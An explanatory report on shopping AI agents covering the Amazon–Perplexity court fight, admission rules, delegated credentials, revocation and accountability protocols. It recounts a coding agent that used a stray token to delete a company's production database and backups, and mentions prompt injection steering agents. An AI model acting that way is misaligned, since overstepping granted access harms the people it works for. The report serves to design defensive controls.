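1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation.
2. The assistant is a tool, however advanced it may be, so it cannot be the one who accesses Amazon's computers.
3. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so Perplexity did not access them either.
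4. The user did, with the assistant's help.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for browsing with an AI tool. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. This goes further than the court did. McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges decided only what "access" meant on the facts before them and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. They also noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

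The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling left Amazon unlikely to win under either the federal or the Californian hacking law, but it did not oblige Amazon to let agents in. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers showed. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, a Meta assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from it.

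Amazon argues that a business may decide whom it deals with. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Kaba adds that Amazon cannot manage security risks from agents it cannot recognise, and cites reports that Comet was vulnerable to phishing and prompt injection. He also argues that the assistant may miss the best price or the option to add a product to an existing delivery.

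Perplexity argues that customers may use whatever tool they like to do what they could do by hand. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group that joined Mozilla and others in a brief supporting Perplexity, stresses that anyone can view most of Amazon's product pages without logging in, and that Comet keeps users' passwords on their own devices. In its appeal, Perplexity accused Amazon of wanting to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The judges were sympathetic to part of this argument. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes them as saying that the ban "would impair consumer choice".

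Amazon's argument about the quality of shopping is its weakest, since customers who accept slower delivery harm mainly themselves. Its complaint about agents disguised as humans is much stronger. Letting users send an agent does not require letting it pass for a human, and a host can't set sensible limits for either if it can't tell them apart.

The ruling fits the view that users are responsible for the tasks they delegate, but it makes them a more obvious target for legal claims. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. He sees a risk that people may incur liability without realising it if websites can forbid visits by contract, but he also thinks hosts need some legal backing to fend off hostile traffic.

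Contract claims can succeed. According to Ropes & Gray, LinkedIn failed on appeal to stop the data company hiQ under the CFAA, but later obtained $500,000 and a permanent ban after a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The small seller is in a worse position than LinkedIn or Amazon because visitors to its public site don't open accounts and may never have agreed to any terms.

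The decision also depends heavily on where the software runs. If an agent on the operator's own servers contacted Amazon directly, a court might find that the operator had accessed the store. The law could then treat two agents differently even though they send Amazon identical requests, which makes little sense to a host concerned only with the traffic. An admission rule should depend on what the agent does when it seeks access.

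### Privacy and the power of large platforms

Shoppers can now look at prices without saying who they are, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation notes that Amazon itself suggests signing out to browse more privately. Requiring agents to name their users at every shop would end that freedom. A seller could then learn that the design firm was in a hurry and quote a higher price. Sellers need the name when there is an order to fulfil or damage to repair. Before that, a pseudonym is usually enough, provided that somebody trustworthy can connect it to a person if harm occurs.

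Agents raise a separate privacy concern because they see their users' accounts. Chesney found that Comet had sent private account information to Perplexity's servers. This could be true even if passwords stayed on the user's device, as claimed, since a screenshot of an order history reveals a good deal without containing a password. In the similar dispute over Muse, Amazon told reporters that the assistant appears to capture and store login details, while Meta says it cannot see them. A host has a reasonable interest in how agents handle its customers' data, but it can set a standard for this without excluding all outside agents.

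Some software agents need to go unrecognised. The Electronic Frontier Foundation describes how journalists at ProPublica used software that posed as an ordinary Amazon customer and found that the site's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. Researchers used automated enquiries to show that Airbnb hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. If those programs had declared that they were automated, the companies could have shown them something different. A rule requiring agents to declare themselves therefore needs an exception for research, perhaps with an outside body that knows who the researchers are.

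The broader objection is that admission rules let a large platform choose its own competitors. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon and does not compare prices across sites, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. If Amazon excludes outside agents but lets every customer use Rufus, its store becomes semi-closed, because customers can still buy there but can't send an agent that might lead them to a cheaper shop. As some evidence that such exclusion is expensive, the brief cites Charles Duan's estimate that restrictions on airfare comparison services cost consumers $7.3 billion a year. The estimate concerns airlines and comes from a brief that argues for one side, so it is better evidence that exclusion raises costs than of how large those costs are likely to be in online retail.

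Hosts reply that they pay for the servers and face angry customers when an agent orders the wrong thing. This justifies limiting traffic, requiring identification at the point of sale and blocking agents that cause damage, but not holding the host's own agent to a lower standard. A regulator could require large platforms to admit any declared agent that meets the same published conditions as their own, and leave small sellers free to refuse whomever they like, since a shopper turned away by a small seller can easily go elsewhere. Agents would also have more reason to declare themselves, because large platforms could no longer exclude them merely for being agents.

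### An admission rule for the chair marketplace

The marketplace in the chair purchase could adopt the following rule. The numbers are illustrative, and the marketplace should adjust them as it gains experience:

1. **Scope.** The rule covers programs that choose their own steps and browse or order for a user. It does not cover password managers, screen readers or similar aids that a person directs step by step.
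2. **Declaration.** Every agent declares itself. All visitors, declared or not, may request up to 30 pages a minute, and declared agents may request up to 60.
3. **Browsing.** A declared agent may compare offers under a pseudonym.
4. **Ordering.** Before its first order, an agent names its user and its operator. The marketplace passes the user's name to the supplier that accepts the order, and to anyone who presents evidence that the agent harmed them.
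5. **Spending.** The user sets a ceiling for each order, with €5,000 as the default maximum. The marketplace holds any order above the ceiling until a person confirms it through a channel that the agent cannot use. Users who want a higher maximum provide a deposit or insurance.
6. **Enquiries to sellers.** Agents send enquiries to listed sellers through the marketplace, which queues them so that the total never exceeds the capacity each seller has stated.
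7. **Testing.** The operator, not the user, tests each major version on a dummy shop, including attempts to exceed the limits on spending and enquiries.
8. **Equal treatment.** The marketplace's own agent follows the same rule. If the marketplace refuses an agent, it gives a reason, and the user or operator can appeal to someone outside the sales department.

A design firm that set a ceiling of €3,000 would have had to confirm the order for 200 chairs in person. An inattentive employee might still have approved it, but the firm would have found it harder to blame the marketplace. The sixth clause also covers the 500 agents that each send 20 harmless enquiries at once. If the small seller could answer 1,000 enquiries a minute, the marketplace would spread the 10,000 enquiries over ten minutes, and the site would stay online. But buyers would wait longer, and the marketplace would learn which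 offers they compare, so it should delete those records once nobody needs them to investigate a complaint.

A café that wants four chairs has little to do. Its agent declares itself, and the café gives its name and a spending ceiling. Operators bear most of the cost and can spread it over many users, though testing will be a heavier expense for a new operator with few customers than for an established one. The marketplace could reduce that expense by providing the dummy shop for free.

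An agent can avoid the queue by going directly to a seller's public website, so the small seller still needs its own cap. The fourth clause also depends on users supplying accurate names. If a marketplace accepts names without checking them, it will eventually refer a victim to someone who has no connection to the agent.

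## Proving on whose behalf an agent acts

The admission rule for the chair marketplace requires an agent to name its user before its first order, but the agent could name the wrong firm because of a configuration error or because somebody set it up to deceive. The marketplace therefore needs evidence of which agent is placing the order, which user it acts for and what that user has allowed it to do. Engineers use "authentication" for checking identity and "authorisation" for checking permissions.

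### When an agent logs in as its user

The easiest way to let an agent shop is to give it the firm's username and password. The marketplace then sees an ordinary login by the design firm and cannot tell whether an employee or a program is using the account. After the order for 200 chairs, the marketplace's records would not show whether a person mistyped a number or an agent made a mistake. The agent could also do anything else the account allows, such as changing the delivery address. To shut it out, the firm would have to change the password, which would also lock out its own staff.

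Services often log an agent's requests exactly as if the user had made them. South (2025) calls this impersonation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity. The problem is worst with agents that operate a web browser, because they press the same buttons as a person.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. An API key is a long password that one program uses to access another. If five agents share a key, a host that traces damage to the key still can't tell which of the five caused it.

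### A credential with two identities

Alternatively, the agent can have its own identity and carry proof of the user's permission. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers for AI systems, and *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) connected such identifiers to users. According to *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the latter proposal adds a new token to two existing standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. The token contains the agent's identifier, a list of its capabilities and details of the delegation.

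OAuth lets people give a program limited access to an account without revealing their password. Someone who connects a calendar app to an email account has probably used it. The person logs in with the email service and approves the request. An authorisation server then issues a token, which the app presents from then on. The server signs the token with a private key, a secret number that only it holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the token.

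In an ordinary login, the token identifies only the user. A delegated token identifies both the user, typically in a field called "sub" (for subject), and the agent, in a field called "act" (for actor). A simplified credential for the chair purchase could look like this:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The marketplace's authorisation server | Tells the host which public key to use |
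| User ("sub") | The design firm | Names the party that answers |
| Agent ("act") | Purchasing agent no. 7, with its operator's name | Distinguishes the agent from the firm's staff |
| Agent's public key | A long number | Lets the agent prove that the credential is its own |
| Valid at | The chair marketplace | Prevents use elsewhere |
| Permitted action | Buying office chairs | Excludes everything else the account can do |
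| Quantity | 20 in total | Limits the order |
| Maximum price | 300,000 cents (€3,000) in total | Limits the cost |
| Valid | 1 June, 09:00, to 8 June, 09:00 | Ends the permission after seven days |
| Passing on | Price comparison only | Stops other agents from buying |
| Signature | Made with the issuer's private key | Reveals any alteration |

The fields for quantity, price, expiry and the agent's key resemble those in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 for purchases by agents. Even a simple price limit can fail if its units are misread. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. If the marketplace mistook 300,000 cents for €300,000, only the quantity limit would still stop the €28,000 order.

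### Checking the €28,000 order

When the agent submits its order for 200 chairs, the marketplace should run six checks:

1. **Signature.** It checks the credential with the issuer's public key. Nobody has altered the credential, so the order passes.
2. **Holder.** It sends the agent a random number to sign with the agent's own private key. The signature matches the public key in the credential, so the order passes. A thief who had copied only the credential would fail here.
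3. **Validity.** The seven days have not run out and the firm has not withdrawn its permission, so the order passes.
4. **Action.** The agent may buy chairs, so the order passes.
5. **Quantity.** The agent may buy 20 chairs and wants 200, so the order fails.
6. **Price.** The agent may spend €3,000 and wants to spend €28,000, so the order fails again.

The marketplace can now refuse the order or ask the firm. South describes an existing standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, for sending such a question to the user's phone while the agent continues other work. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code, not a language model, to run the checks, so an agent cannot get past them by persuasion.

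The words "in total" in the credential are essential. Ten separate orders of 20 chairs at €140 each would cost €2,800 apiece and pass all six checks, and the firm would still end up with 200 chairs and a bill for €28,000. The marketplace therefore needs a running total:

amount already ordered + new order ≤ limit.

Even this can fail if two orders arrive at the same moment and the software checks both against the old total. In *Provable Authority*, a white paper about their own company's product, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose reserving the money before approving an order, so that a second order cannot spend it.

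The checks achieve little if the permission is too broad. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS, published an account of how a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups. The agent ran into a login problem during a routine task, found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's hosting provider. According to Crane, the company had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions.

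The token was genuine, and the provider's system accepted an action that the token allowed. The request would have failed the fourth check if the token had covered only domains, and the second if the provider had tied the token to the program the company created it for. Crane's account gives only one side, but the problem with broad tokens is the same whoever was most to blame.

### Passing authority from agent to agent

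Suppose the purchasing agent asks another company's agent to compare prices. If it hands over its own credential and key, the second agent can buy chairs too. It should instead obtain a new credential for the second agent that may narrow the original permission but never widen it:

- new permissions ⊆ old permissions
- new spending limit ≤ old spending limit
- new expiry ≤ old expiry

The price-comparison agent might receive permission to read prices for one day, with a spending limit of zero. A host it visits should be able to check every link back to the design firm, because a valid last link gives the agent no authority if an earlier agent had no right to grant it.

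South describes two ways of making the narrower credential. In token exchange, the purchasing agent asks the authorisation server for one. The server can refuse the request and keeps a central record, but the agent must contact it every time. The other way uses tokens that the holder can restrict without contacting anyone, such as macaroons. Adding a restriction to a macaroon replaces its signature:

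new signature = H(old signature, restriction),

where H is a one-way function, meaning that nobody can feasibly work backwards from its result. The next agent receives only the new signature, so it can add further restrictions but cannot remove this one. This is faster and suits agents that work for different companies, but the issuer may not know which credentials exist.

The narrowing rule limits each credential but not total spending. If the purchasing agent gave two other agents a limit of €3,000 each, neither credential would exceed the original, yet together the agents could spend €6,000. Either the purchasing agent has to divide its budget, or somebody has to count spending across all the agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a system that tracks budgets and past actions. The system's guarantee assumes that it decides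 on requests one at a time, so the problem of simultaneous orders returns.

Current standards are weakest for long chains of delegation. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but lacks a way to link several steps, and AP2's current specification does not cover delegation between shopping agents.

### Cancelling a credential

Two days after authorising the purchase, the firm finds 20 second-hand chairs nearby and no longer needs the agent. The credential is valid for another five days. If the agent misses the message to stop, or somebody has stolen its credential and key, the marketplace may accept an order that nobody at the firm wants. The signature is still correct because it shows only what the firm allowed on 1 June.

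The simplest remedy is to make credentials expire quickly. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandates in its documentation last one hour. For a seven-day task, the authorisation server could issue one-hour credentials and renew them only while the firm's permission stands. The agent's credential would then stay valid for at most an hour after the firm cancelled its permission.

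An hour is still a long time for software, so the marketplace could check the credential's status with the issuer before every order. That closes the gap almost completely, but orders stop whenever the issuer's server is down, and an outside issuer would learn when and where the agent shops. The issuer can instead notify hosts when it cancels a credential, and the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework provides a common format for these messages. South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, so the one for buying the chairs could be limited to one successful order.

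Cancelling a whole chain is harder because the firm may not know who holds a macaroon that the purchasing agent has passed on. South calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent can continue its part of a task after the agent above it has changed the plan, and that a queued action may take effect after the user has withdrawn approval. The host should therefore check the credential both when the agent submits an order and when the order takes effect.

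If two firms use the same price-comparison agent, one firm's cancellation could also remove access that the other still authorizes. VERA, one of the systems in the survey, treats each grant of authority as a link in a graph. When a firm cancels a grant, VERA removes that link, but the agent keeps its access as long as another valid path reaches it.

### Signed payment mandates

AP2 applies these ideas to purchases. Each purchase uses two signed records of permission, called mandates. The checkout mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate goes to the companies that provide and process the payment, and covers how much the agent may spend. Each mandate starts as an open version containing the user's conditions and ends as a closed version for a specific purchase.

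If nobody at the firm wants to wait at a screen while the agent shops, the purchase works as follows:

1. The agent drafts open mandates for 20 chairs of certain models and a price of up to €3,000. It includes its own public key, so that no other agent can use them.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control, shows the conditions to an employee, who confirms her identity and signs.
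3. The agent fills a basket, and the supplier signs the resulting offer.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that offer. Each contains a hash of the offer, a short code that would change if anyone altered the offer.
5. The supplier compares the basket with the conditions in the checkout mandate, while the payment provider compares the price with those in the payment mandate.
6. Both sides issue signed receipts.

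The order for 200 chairs would go through only if the supplier failed to reject the quantity and the payment provider failed to reject the price. The quantity must match exactly. If the supplier had only 19 chairs left, an order for 19 would fail too, and the supplier could ask the firm to approve a new basket.

Dividing the mandates also protects the firm's bargaining position, because the supplier doesn't need to see the €3,000 limit. Seeing it might tempt the supplier to raise its price. A supplier that processes its own payments could still see the limit.

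The mandates are weak at the first step because the agent drafts the conditions that the employee signs. If it writes 200 chairs and €28,000, and she approves after a glance, every later check will pass even if those figures are wrong. Yan's permission experiment suggests that this danger is realistic. AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign in place of the user. The signature then proves only that the provider vouches for the user's consent, which is poor evidence if the firm and the provider disagree about whether the user consented.

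In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what the firm approved, what the supplier offered and what the agent accepted. AP2 does not specify how to resolve the dispute. Whether the firm must pay when its agent exceeds a mandate depends on contract law.

### How shops recognise agents

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a shop tell whether a visitor is a reputable agent long before the visitor places an order. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the agent signs its messages, and the shop or its web-hosting provider checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. Visa designed the protocol so that shops would not have to rebuild their checkout pages. Help Net Security's *Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* reports that an agent can also attach payment details. The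 first specifications applied only to Visa's own network.

Visa's registry shows that Visa has approved the agent, whereas an AP2 mandate shows that the firm has approved the purchase. A well-regarded agent that gets quantities wrong would pass Visa's check but fail AP2's. Shops that rely on the registry also let one payment company decide which agents look trustworthy.

Both articles connect the protocol to a general method of signing web requests. Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main internet standards body, uses the same method for agents that browse public websites. South likens it to a passport. With it, the small seller, whose public site has no login, could have seen which company's platform the flood of enquiries came from and contacted that company, though the signature would not have named the design firm. But agents can still visit without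 signing, and if the seller blocked all unsigned visitors, it would also lose customers who browse for themselves.

### Stronger ways to bind an agent to a person

An ordinary credential proves that somebody with the right key approved the agent, but not that the right person was holding the key or that the agent is still running the same program. Three research projects try to prove more.

#### A face

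Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar (2026), in *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority*, combine the permission with a scan of the user's face. Software first writes the agent's identifier and its task as a string of bits, with extra bits that allow a decoder to correct errors. It turns the face scan into a second string of the same length and combines the two with the operation ⊕, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they match:

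token = new scan ⊕ coded task.

The agent carries the token. To check it, an identity provider combines it with the scan that the user gave when signing up:

token ⊕ stored scan = coded task ⊕ (new scan ⊕ stored scan).

If both scans show the same person, they differ in only a few bits, and the decoder corrects these errors to recover the task. Scans of different people differ in too many bits to correct, so the provider recovers nothing.

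In the best result on one set of photographs, the method accepted 96% of genuine matches and no false ones. With tokens four times as long, which have room for more detailed permissions, the share of genuine matches accepted fell to 84.8%. In the basic design, the provider stores the face data without encryption, and people cannot change their faces after a leak. If an agent recruits another agent halfway through a task, the user has to provide a new scan. Benjamin and colleagues leave a more rigorous security analysis to later work. For the chair purchase, the scan would show which employee of the design firm approved the agent, but the marketplace would still need evidence that she may buy on the firm's behalf.

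#### A program

Lin and colleagues aim to prove that an agent is running the program its user registered. They use zero-knowledge proofs, which let one computer prove to another that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data involved. The agent proves first that its owner passed a biometric check, then that its configuration matches a public record on a blockchain, and finally that each step of the task followed from the one before.

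On an ordinary Apple computer, the first proof took 15 seconds to produce, the second 31 seconds, and each step of the task about 40 seconds. A task of three steps therefore needed about 163 seconds of proving, and an agent that compared 100 offers one at a time could need more than an hour. Checking each proof takes less than a tenth of a second. Every user and every agent also needs an entry on the blockchain, and the network charges a fee for each registration.

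The program ran for only 9 to 19 milliseconds at each stage, which is too short for a large language model to have produced an answer. The proofs therefore presumably cover the software around the model and not the model's reasoning, which limits what they can show about an agent whose decisions come mainly from the model. If a faulty program ordered 200 chairs, the proofs would still confirm that it had run as registered.

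#### An identifier without a central registrar

An ordinary credential depends on an issuer that every host trusts. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose decentralised identifiers instead. The holder creates such an identifier from its own public key and records it on a blockchain. A human owner then signs a delegation, for example to trade up to $50,000 between two dates. An agent is authorised at time *t* only if

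the person owns the agent, and has delegated the action, and start ≤ *t* ≤ end, and nobody has revoked the delegation.

Here *t* is the time when the blockchain finalizes a transaction, not when someone sends it. If the firm cancels the permission seconds before the agent places an order, the order may still become final before the cancellation does.

Ramil and colleagues also want to detect when somebody secretly replaces an agent's model. Hosts cannot inspect the model directly, so they would compare the agent's behaviour, such as its response time and how often it refuses requests, with its registered profile. An agent registered as responding within 200 milliseconds would look suspicious if it took 220. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison misses any replacement that keeps every measured behaviour within the permitted range. For example, a slightly more dishonest model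 might respond just as quickly. So far the proposal consists of a formal model and a plan for building it, with no trial on real agents.

The costs and benefits of the three compare as follows:

| Binding | What it proves | Main cost | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face (Benjamin and colleagues) | A person whose face matches the user's approved this agent and task | Some failed scans, and a new scan for each added agent | Face data, to the identity provider |
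| Program (Lin and colleagues) | The registered program ran in the stated order | 15 to 40 seconds per proof, plus blockchain fees | The public link between a user's identifier and the agent |
| Decentralised identifier (Ramil and colleagues) | The holder of a certain key delegated the action | A shared blockchain and continuous monitoring | Keys, and how the agent behaves |

None of these stronger methods would have done much to stop the order for 200 chairs, because it came from the right firm's agent. An ordinary credential with a quantity and a price limit would have stopped it at far lower cost. The stronger methods make more sense when impostors are the main danger and the stakes justify the delay, such as when a company gives an agent access to its bank account. A decentralised identifier is also no substitute for knowing who the owner is. Anyone can create one cheaply, so the small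 seller could trace the outage to a valid key and still not know whom to ask for €40,000.

### What a valid credential cannot show

Suppose that a prompt injection on a seller's page leads the purchasing agent to buy 20 unsteady chairs for €2,900. Every signature is correct and the purchase is within every limit, but nobody at the firm wanted those chairs. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. More detailed limits, such as a list of approved chair models, would help, but a firm that specified everything would have little reason to use an agent.

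Credentials can also be stolen. Tying a credential to the agent's private key stops a thief who has copied only the credential from using it. But a thief who takes over the computer on which the agent runs can use the key as well, and the marketplace cannot tell the resulting orders from genuine ones. The firm then looks responsible for something it neither did nor allowed. Giving credentials low limits and short lifetimes contains the damage, which is another reason to do so even with a trusted agent.

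Registration can also give a false impression of accountability. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools, has let programs register themselves automatically. South warns that an open registration service gives each program an identifier without connecting it to any developer or company. An agent can therefore have a name, a key and a complete record of its visits even though no one is accountable for it.

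More reliable identification can expose the firm's plans, because shops that all see the same identifier from the purchasing agent can combine their records. South suggests credentials that prove a single fact, for example that the agent may spend €3,000, without revealing whose agent it is, but concedes that fitting them into existing standards and regulations is difficult. The marketplace's rule that agents may browse under a pseudonym solves part of the problem.

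### Who can issue and cancel credentials

A passport is useful because border officials everywhere recognise the governments that issue passports. Agents have no equivalent. Microsoft, Okta and other companies sell systems for managing agents' identities, but South notes that these work together only to a limited extent, so an agent may need a separate identity for each. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the main standards in April 2026 and found none that covers an agent's identity from creation to removal. The most relevant work stands roughly as follows:

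| Body | Work | State |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | OAuth 2.0 | In wide use, but handles only one step of delegation well |
| IETF | Agent identity draft (AIMS) | One group's proposal, with its security sections unfinished in April 2026 |
| IETF | Web Bot Auth | A proposal with support from companies such as Cloudflare |
| OpenID Foundation | Tokens that name both user and agent, and shared cancellation signals | Building blocks exist, but approval by phone would not keep up with fast agents |
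| NIST, the US standards agency | Concept paper on agent identity, and an AI Agent Standards Initiative begun in February 2026 | The paper names five areas of focus but gives no instructions for building anything |
| FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure login | AP2, which Google has donated to it | Version 0.2, with further work in two technical groups |

Zhou and Zhang point to common standards for identifying the parties to a connection and for granting broad permissions. Limiting an agent's authority to a particular operation, such as buying 20 chairs for at most €3,000, still depends mainly on newer research systems.

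Methods for identifying agents are therefore more developed than methods for controlling what they may do, and methods for cancelling their authority across several companies are the least developed. Technical work alone will not solve this last problem, because a company in one country has no general duty to honour a cancellation from an identity provider in another, and a host that never checks for cancellations will not detect one.

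A single marketplace can avoid most of this. It can have an employee of the design firm log in, then issue the credential itself, check every order against it and cancel the credential within seconds. It doesn't need a worldwide authority because it is both issuer and host. The small seller's public website is outside that arrangement and can currently get, at most, a signature that identifies the agent's operator.

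## Setting duties, keeping records and tracing actions

An agent that satisfies an admission rule can still do damage once inside the marketplace. The host can make a harmful action technically impossible, which is called regimentation, or leave it possible but attach duties and sanctions to it, which is called norm regulation. *Regulated MAS*, a chapter by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues on rules for multi-agent systems, credits this distinction to Jones and Sergot.

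### Blocking an action or forbidding it

The marketplace can regiment a purchase cap because every order passes through its software, which refuses any order priced above the user's cap. Breaches cannot occur, so nobody has to detect or punish them.

The marketplace's software can't guarantee that agents meet the duty not to overload sellers, because an agent can send enquiries straight to a seller's own website, outside the software's control. Noriega and colleagues give an example from banking. A bank's software can ensure that an account is never overdrawn, but it can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. The bank can only forbid this and penalise it afterwards.

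| | Purchase cap | Duty not to overload sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Regimentation | Norm regulation |
| Where the action happens | In the marketplace's software | On the seller's website |
| What the host must do | Check each order before accepting it | Detect a breach, find the user and impose a sanction |
| Main weakness | It also blocks justified exceptions | The harm comes before the response |

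Blocking works best when software can check an action by comparing numbers and a mistake would be hard to reverse. It works badly for rules that require judgment, such as a duty to describe goods honestly. It can also stop legitimate actions in exceptional cases. If a burst pipe ruins the design firm's furniture, the firm may need 40 chairs, so the admission rule lets a person confirm an order above the ceiling.

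Duties bind people even when agents perform the actions. Noriega and colleagues compare the user to a business owner whose accountant prepares a government filing. The owner bears the consequences of a bad filing unless the accountant broke the rules of accountancy. An operator that supplies a faulty agent is in much the same position as an accountant who broke those rules. The rules for agents must also be compatible. If one rule required agents to confirm stock with every seller just before ordering, and another capped their total enquiries at 60 a minute, an agent comparing 100 sellers might be unable to obey both.

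### Writing a duty that someone can check

"Agents must not overload sellers" is too vague to enforce, because it doesn't define overloading or specify who owes the duty. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2018), in *Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT*, use a standard form with four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result).

The debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes true. Two duties for the chair marketplace could be:

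- C(design firm, small seller, the firm's agent visits the seller's site, the agent sends at most 60 enquiries in any minute)
- C(design firm, small seller, the seller presents evidence that the agent harmed it, the firm explains what happened within three working days)

The form has no separate place for a deadline, so the deadline has to be part of the result. Without a deadline, the firm could put off explaining indefinitely and never be in breach.

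Software can track the state of each duty. The duty to explain is *conditional* until the seller presents its evidence. It then becomes *detached*, which means the firm owes the explanation. It is *satisfied* if the firm explains in time and *violated* if it does not. A duty that can no longer take effect has *expired*. The limit on enquiries is even easier to check, because the seller's server only has to count whether there are more than 60.

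Baldoni and colleagues make the agent the debtor. The duties above name the firm instead, because a program cannot compensate anyone. The firm could not create these duties by instructing its agent, since the seller is not a party to that instruction. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) distinguishes delegation contracts, which authorise someone to act for one principal, from collaboration contracts between parties that are each accountable in their own right. The marketplace's terms would have to create a collaboration contract.

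### Accepting the duty to account in advance

Baldoni and colleagues use the term computational accountability for software's ability to trace, evaluate and communicate who is accountable for what. Their protocol, ADOPT (accountability-driven organization programming technique), addresses a weakness in earlier systems, where an agent could take on a role without knowing all the goals that came with it. If the agent then failed at a goal it had no plan for, neither side was clearly at fault, because the agent had never accepted the goal and the organisation had no way to know what the agent could do.

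ADOPT follows five principles:

1. All interactions that might need explaining take place within one organisation.
2. An agent can join only by taking on a role that the organisation defines.
3. The agent learns which powers the role includes before accepting it.
4. The agent is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted.
5. The agent can ask for what it needs to achieve a goal, and the organisation can accept or reject the request.

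The protocol has two phases. In the first, the marketplace offers the purchasing agent the role of buyer and lists its powers, such as sending enquiries and paying suppliers. The agent can decline or apply. By applying, it promises to accept a duty for each power if the marketplace admits it. The marketplace then accepts or rejects the application, and a successful agent confirms that it has taken on the role. For the power to pay, the resulting duty is

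C(agent, marketplace, C(agent, supplier, pay), pay).

The inner commitment is a promise to pay the supplier. Once the agent makes that promise, it also has a duty to the marketplace to keep the promise, so the marketplace may demand an explanation if the supplier receives no money.

The second phase deals with particular goals. Suppose the marketplace asks the agent to keep its enquiries within each seller's capacity while it shops, and the agent needs a list of those capacities. After each step, the system records a new duty:

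| Step | New duty | How someone breaches it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent offers to accept the goal if it receives the list | The agent must agree if the marketplace accepts this condition and makes a formal request | The agent refuses the formal request |
| The marketplace accepts the condition | The marketplace must supply the list once it has made the request and the agent has agreed | The marketplace supplies no list |
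| The agent agrees to the formal request | The agent must achieve the goal once it has the list | The agent has the list but overloads a seller anyway |

If the list never arrives, the agent's duty expires and the marketplace is in breach. The record therefore shows who has to explain the failure, without anyone inspecting the agent's code.

What both sides take for granted is harder to record. In an example from Baldoni and colleagues, Carol hires Alice to paint a room white after Bob has repaired the walls. Bob uses a dark filler because nobody told him which colour to use, and Alice now needs twice as much paint. She could have made light-coloured walls a condition, but she didn't think of it. Agents built on language models may do worse, because the protocol relies on agents knowing what they can achieve. Reid and colleagues list misstated confidence among the common faults of these models.

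Baldoni and colleagues leave out sanctions and concentrate on whether agents complete their tasks. They postpone most discussion of the duty not to interfere with others, which is at issue in the outage. The example above gets around this by making restraint a goal that the agent accepts. ADOPT also applies only within one organisation, so it would not cover enquiries to the small seller's public website unless the marketplace's rules extended to them.

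*Reimagining Robust Distributed Systems through Accountable MAS* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version, which specifies who may ask whom for an account, about which task, under what condition and in what form. Baldoni and colleagues programmed an example with five factory robots. If a delivery of metal plates is late, the robot arm asks the feed belt how many plates remain. With five to ten left, production slows to 70% of normal speed. With two to four it slows to 30%, and with fewer it stops. The account is useful because it contains a number the arm can respond to. The small seller could likewise have a right to ask how many enquiries an agent had sent, and when.

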